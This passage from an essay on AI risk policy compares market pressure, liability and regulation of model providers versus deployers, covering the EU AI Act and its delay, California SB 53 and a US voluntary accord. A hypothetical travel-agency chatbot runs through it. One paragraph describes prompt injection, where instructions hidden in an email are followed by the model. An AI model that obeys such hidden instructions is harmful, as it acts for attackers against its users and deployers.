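| Can the company pay? | Yes | Usually | Often not |
| Will it escape lawsuits? | Often, but customers complain | Usually | Less often, though proof is hard |
| Cheaper to administer | The market | Regulation | Liability, if it works |
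| Better approach | Market pressure | Rules and official testing | Rules, with liability as well |

Market pressure works best on frequent errors, because the agency hears about them before any regulator could and loses money on them. Courts add little pressure, since few customers would sue over a $50 mistake.

The market handles diffuse harms worst. When a chatbot understates the refunds of 20,000 customers who never find out, *q* is close to zero and the agency keeps the money. Bengio and colleagues describe this market failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Kolstad and colleagues suggest regulation alone for harms that affect many people but are too small for each victim to recognise. A consumer regulator could find the refund problem by asking the chatbot a few hundred questions whose answers the regulator already knew. It would have to test the agency's chatbot rather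 than the provider's model, because the right answers depend on the agency's refund terms.

Rules are useful for tail risks because they do not depend on the deployer's ability to pay. Shavell gives nuclear accidents and asbestos as examples of harm that can exceed a company's assets. But a regulator cannot measure a breach probability of one in 200 million interactions any better than the agency can. The regulator is more likely to succeed with rules about things it can check, such as which records a chatbot can open. Large deployers with valuable reputations still have reason to do more than the rules require, and liability strengthens that incentive.

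### Faults that only one side can fix

A model provider can fix a weakness once for all its customers. If a model follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in an email, every deployer whose chatbot reads email has the same weakness. Customers of a closed model cannot fix the model themselves. Each deployer could add its own filter, but 1,000 filters cost more than one fix, and some of them will be bad.

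Other faults come only from how the deployer uses the model. The provider does not decide, and may not know, whether a travel agency gives its chatbot access to passport records or whether an employer lets software reject applicants without a human reading their applications. A model that is safe enough to draft marketing emails may be unsuitable for medical advice, and improving the model will not make a hospital assign someone to review its answers.

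The best-known failures are evidence against regulating only the model providers. Better models might have helped, but Deloitte and Replit could have taken cheap precautions themselves, and Air Canada could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own website. However, these cases may not be typical of future harm. A serious fault in a widely used model could be a tail risk that is missing from a list of past failures because it has not happened yet.

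The case for adding rules for deployers depends on how much of the risk comes from the model. Suppose each agency's expected loss is $200,000 a year, and a rule makes the provider remove 90% of the part that comes from the model. The agency's $60,000 precaution would then halve the remaining loss.

| Share of risk from the model | Expected loss after the provider's repair | Saving from the agency's precaution | Net gain from the precaution |
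|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $56,000 | $28,000 | −$32,000 |
| 40% | $128,000 | $64,000 | $4,000 |
| 20% | $164,000 | $82,000 | $22,000 |

If supervising each agency costs $10,000 a year, requiring agencies to buy the precaution is worthwhile only when less than a third of the risk comes from the model. Above that share, regulating the provider alone is better, and in the first row the agency should not buy the precaution at all. Nobody seems to have measured this share for any real use of AI, and it must differ greatly between a chatbot with no access to customer records and an agent that can make payments.

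Providers are also easier to supervise because there are so few of them. A regulator could examine ten providers closely but could only sample the many thousands of deployers. A weak minimum standard for deployers can also backfire if it lets the provider do less.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act regulates both model providers and the companies that deploy AI, but its rules for providers of general models started first. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, dates those rules from August 2, 2025, and their enforcement from a year later. The duties listed by the European Commission include technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. *Article 55* of the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models, which can pose "systemic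 risk", to evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The definition of systemic risk includes the possibility that a risk will spread at scale through the companies that use the model. The Act applies to any provider that sells in the EU, wherever it is based, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text (2026).

Deployers' main duties concern high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, these include sorting job applications, scoring credit and keeping critical infrastructure safe. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk even when they follow the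 instructions, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must also tell workers before using such a system on them. A model provider cannot take most of these precautions.

None of these deployer duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law of July 8, moved the start date for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on August 2, 2028. The law's stated reason for the delay is that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. European Parliament Research reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI by October 2026.

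The delay may last longer for some deployers. A high-risk system already on the market or in use before the new date is exempt from the rules until its design changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that installs recruitment software in November 2027 could therefore avoid these duties for years, which gives employers a reason to install it before the new date.

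For at least another year, the EU will come fairly close to regulating model providers alone. Deployers already have to obey the Act's bans on certain uses and support their staff's understanding of AI, though the *Digital Omnibus* weakened the second duty. The travel agency would notice little change even in 2028, because a customer service chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. The agency's passport records fall under data protection law, which requires companies to secure personal data and report most breaches within 72 hours, whether or not AI was involved.

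California's SB 53 applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Since January 2026, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue have had to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Developers also have to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, so a large developer that saw a 20% chance of getting caught would expect to pay at most $200,000 per violation. The EU can fine providers of general models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

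The American government has so far relied on voluntary commitments instead of a federal law. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The voluntary accord of September 29 covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it. They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, with January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies met with the president's AI task force before the announcement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force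 sets deadline for external auditor*.

A deadline for hiring an auditor does not determine what the auditor can see or which standard it will apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the accord a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the peanut audits showed that the question is fair.

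### Helping the market work

Some rules let companies choose their own precautions but give them better information. These rules are most useful for deployers that would act on a risk if they knew about it.

Incident reporting lets companies learn from other companies' failures. In draft guidance on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) says reports should help authorities correct problems in time and build public trust. It also tries to match the reporting system of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so that companies do not have to describe one incident in several ways. But the Act requires reports only of serious incidents and widespread infringements involving high-risk systems, and of serious incidents involving the most advanced models. Companies would not have to report ordinary chatbots' near misses, which are far more common than breaches and so reveal a change in risk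 sooner.

Suppose each of 1,000 travel agencies has one near miss a year and reports a tenth of them. The regulator would receive about eight reports a month. If a model update tripled the danger, reports would rise to 25 a month, which the regulator should notice quickly. Actual breaches would rise from five a year to 15, so the regulator might see only one in the first month and miss the increase.

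To get near-miss reports, a regulator has to protect those who report honestly. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an unintentional violation that a pilot reports within ten days. AI deployers would need similar protection, a common definition of a near miss, and some measure of how much each system is used. They would also need logs, and someone to read them, to notice near misses.

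Disclosure rules could help buyers tell safer models from others. Shavell assumes that a regulator cannot pass on everything it knows, because some information is too technical for companies to use. When the regulator can explain a danger in terms deployers can use, telling them about it may work as well as ordering them to deal with it, provided they would bear the loss. For AI, this requires a measure of safety that buyers can understand and an outsider can check. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a product on a model can complain to the European Commission if the provider withholds information that the Act requires. A travel agency that merely installs a chatbot cannot use this channel, so it would have to rely on the chatbot's maker to complain.

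Shared procurement standards give many small buyers the bargaining power of one large buyer. If 100 agencies refused to buy any model without a particular test, the provider would have to pay for a $300,000 investigation once and could recover $3,000 from each agency, so none could free-ride. This works only if enough buyers insist on the same test and a rule sets when an updated model must take it again. Governments are well placed to start, since they buy a great deal and can publish their requirements. The standard must also cover how a model behaves, which most current certificates do not.

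### Why regulators may do no better

Regulators and legislators also neglect disasters that have not happened. Congress began requiring companies to show that new drugs were safe before sale only after a medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans in 1937. The peanut outbreak of 2008 and 2009 helped bring about the Food Safety Modernization Act, which became law in January 2011. The act made food companies plan how to prevent contamination and let the FDA order recalls, which it could previously only request for most foods. The main prevention rules did not apply to large manufacturers until September 2016, almost eight years after the outbreak began.

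Voters and politicians use the availability heuristic too, so moving a decision from companies to government may not lead to an earlier response. The EU's AI Act is partial evidence against this, because the European Commission proposed it in 2021, before any AI disaster. But the EU has since postponed the rules for high-risk systems, and the delay carried little political risk because no disaster was in the news. A disaster can also lead to a bad law aimed at the last accident.

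Regulators often know less than the companies they supervise. Even on nuclear accidents, the American government's estimate was less accurate than the insurers'. A regulator can partly address this by making providers test their own models and hand over the results, but it still needs staff who can recognise a poor test. AI rules may also be out of date by the time they apply. The EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act and will take another four to apply all of it.

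Industries can also shape regulation to suit themselves, as the economist George Stigler argued in 1971. A rule that costs every provider $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from one that earns $20 billion and 40% from one that earns $50 million. Large providers might sincerely support such a rule and also benefit when it drives out smaller rivals. Deployers would then depend on fewer models, which would increase the risk of a correlated loss. Companies can shape a voluntary accord too, because they can refuse any commitment they dislike.

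Rules that delay useful systems can cost more than they save. Suppose a chatbot is worth $500,000 a year to an agency and its customers, with an expected loss of $200,000 a year. A rule that delayed it by a year would cost $300,000. Requiring the $60,000 precaution gains only $40,000 a year, so it would take more than seven years to make up for the delay. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the *Digital Omnibus* allowed more time without fixing this.

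These objections are strongest against detailed rules for many kinds of deployer, where a regulator knows least and the delay affects the most companies. They are weaker against requiring a few large providers to test for dangerous faults and report them. Rules should also be compared with the market as it is, where, as McKinsey's survey suggested, some of the care deployers take already results from rules.

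### How fast to adopt a risky technology

Two economic models reach different conclusions about whether delaying adoption is harmful or prudent. *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models a technology that raises productivity but may turn out to be dangerous. Society learns about the danger over time, and companies that have already adopted the technology may be unable to stop using it after a disaster. The paper concludes that adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence in the technology's safety grows. If the damage would grow along with the technology's productivity, a faster-improving technology should spread more slowly at first. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt too quickly in this model.

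Joshua Gans argues in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if people discover harms mainly by using AI, delaying adoption also delays the discovery, so faster adoption can be better. The case for faster adoption is stronger if companies can stop using a system that turns out to be harmful.

A small example shows how much depends on this. Suppose a tool would earn each of 1,000 agencies $50,000 a year, but has a 10% chance of having a fault that would cost each user $1 million in the first year. Everyone will know by the end of that year whether the fault exists. The expected results over two years are as follows.

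| First-year policy | If time alone reveals the fault | If only use reveals the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone adopts | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| 50 agencies try it | $42.5 million | $42.5 million |
| Everyone waits | $45 million | $0 |

A trial does well in both Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's model. Waiting is best in the first but achieves nothing in the second, because the agencies know no more after a year than they did at the start.

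But the example works only if 50 agencies are enough to reveal the fault. If a system has a 0.5% yearly chance of a breach at each agency, 50 agencies together have only a 22% chance of seeing one in a year. Gans's argument is therefore better suited to frequent errors, which a trial will reveal and an agency can correct, than to tail risks, especially those that nobody can undo. Switching off a chatbot does not recover passport records that an attacker has already copied. Learning from use also requires someone to collect the evidence, so faster adoption makes more sense if deployers report their failures.

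Acemoglu and Lensman's economic model gives a further reason not to regulate providers alone. In their model, a rule that treats every sector the same generally falls short because the possible damage differs between sectors. A rule for a general-purpose AI model has this limitation, since the same AI model may write advertisements and screen job applicants. Only a rule about particular uses can slow adoption where the damage would be greatest without slowing it elsewhere.

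### Limiting the damage

Precautions by providers and deployers mainly make accidents less likely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan think the most neglected defence is societal resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. They also expect people and organisations to change more slowly than AI and to determine how soon its effects arrive. If they are right, society may have time to build this resilience.

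For the travel agency's customers, resilience might mean that governments replace stolen passports quickly and banks require more than a passport number to open an account. If this cut the harm from a breach from $40 million to $20 million, the expected loss across 1,000 agencies would fall from $200 million a year to $100 million. Nobody would need to identify the faulty model or the careless agency. The $60,000 precaution would then reduce expected losses by only $50,000 a year, and the agencies could reasonably stop buying it.

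No agency would pay for better passport checks itself, because nearly all the benefit would go to others. Banks have more reason to pay for them, since they bear much of the cost of fraud. Resilience helps people less when they do not know they have lost anything. For example, an applicant can appeal against a wrong rejection only after learning that software made it.
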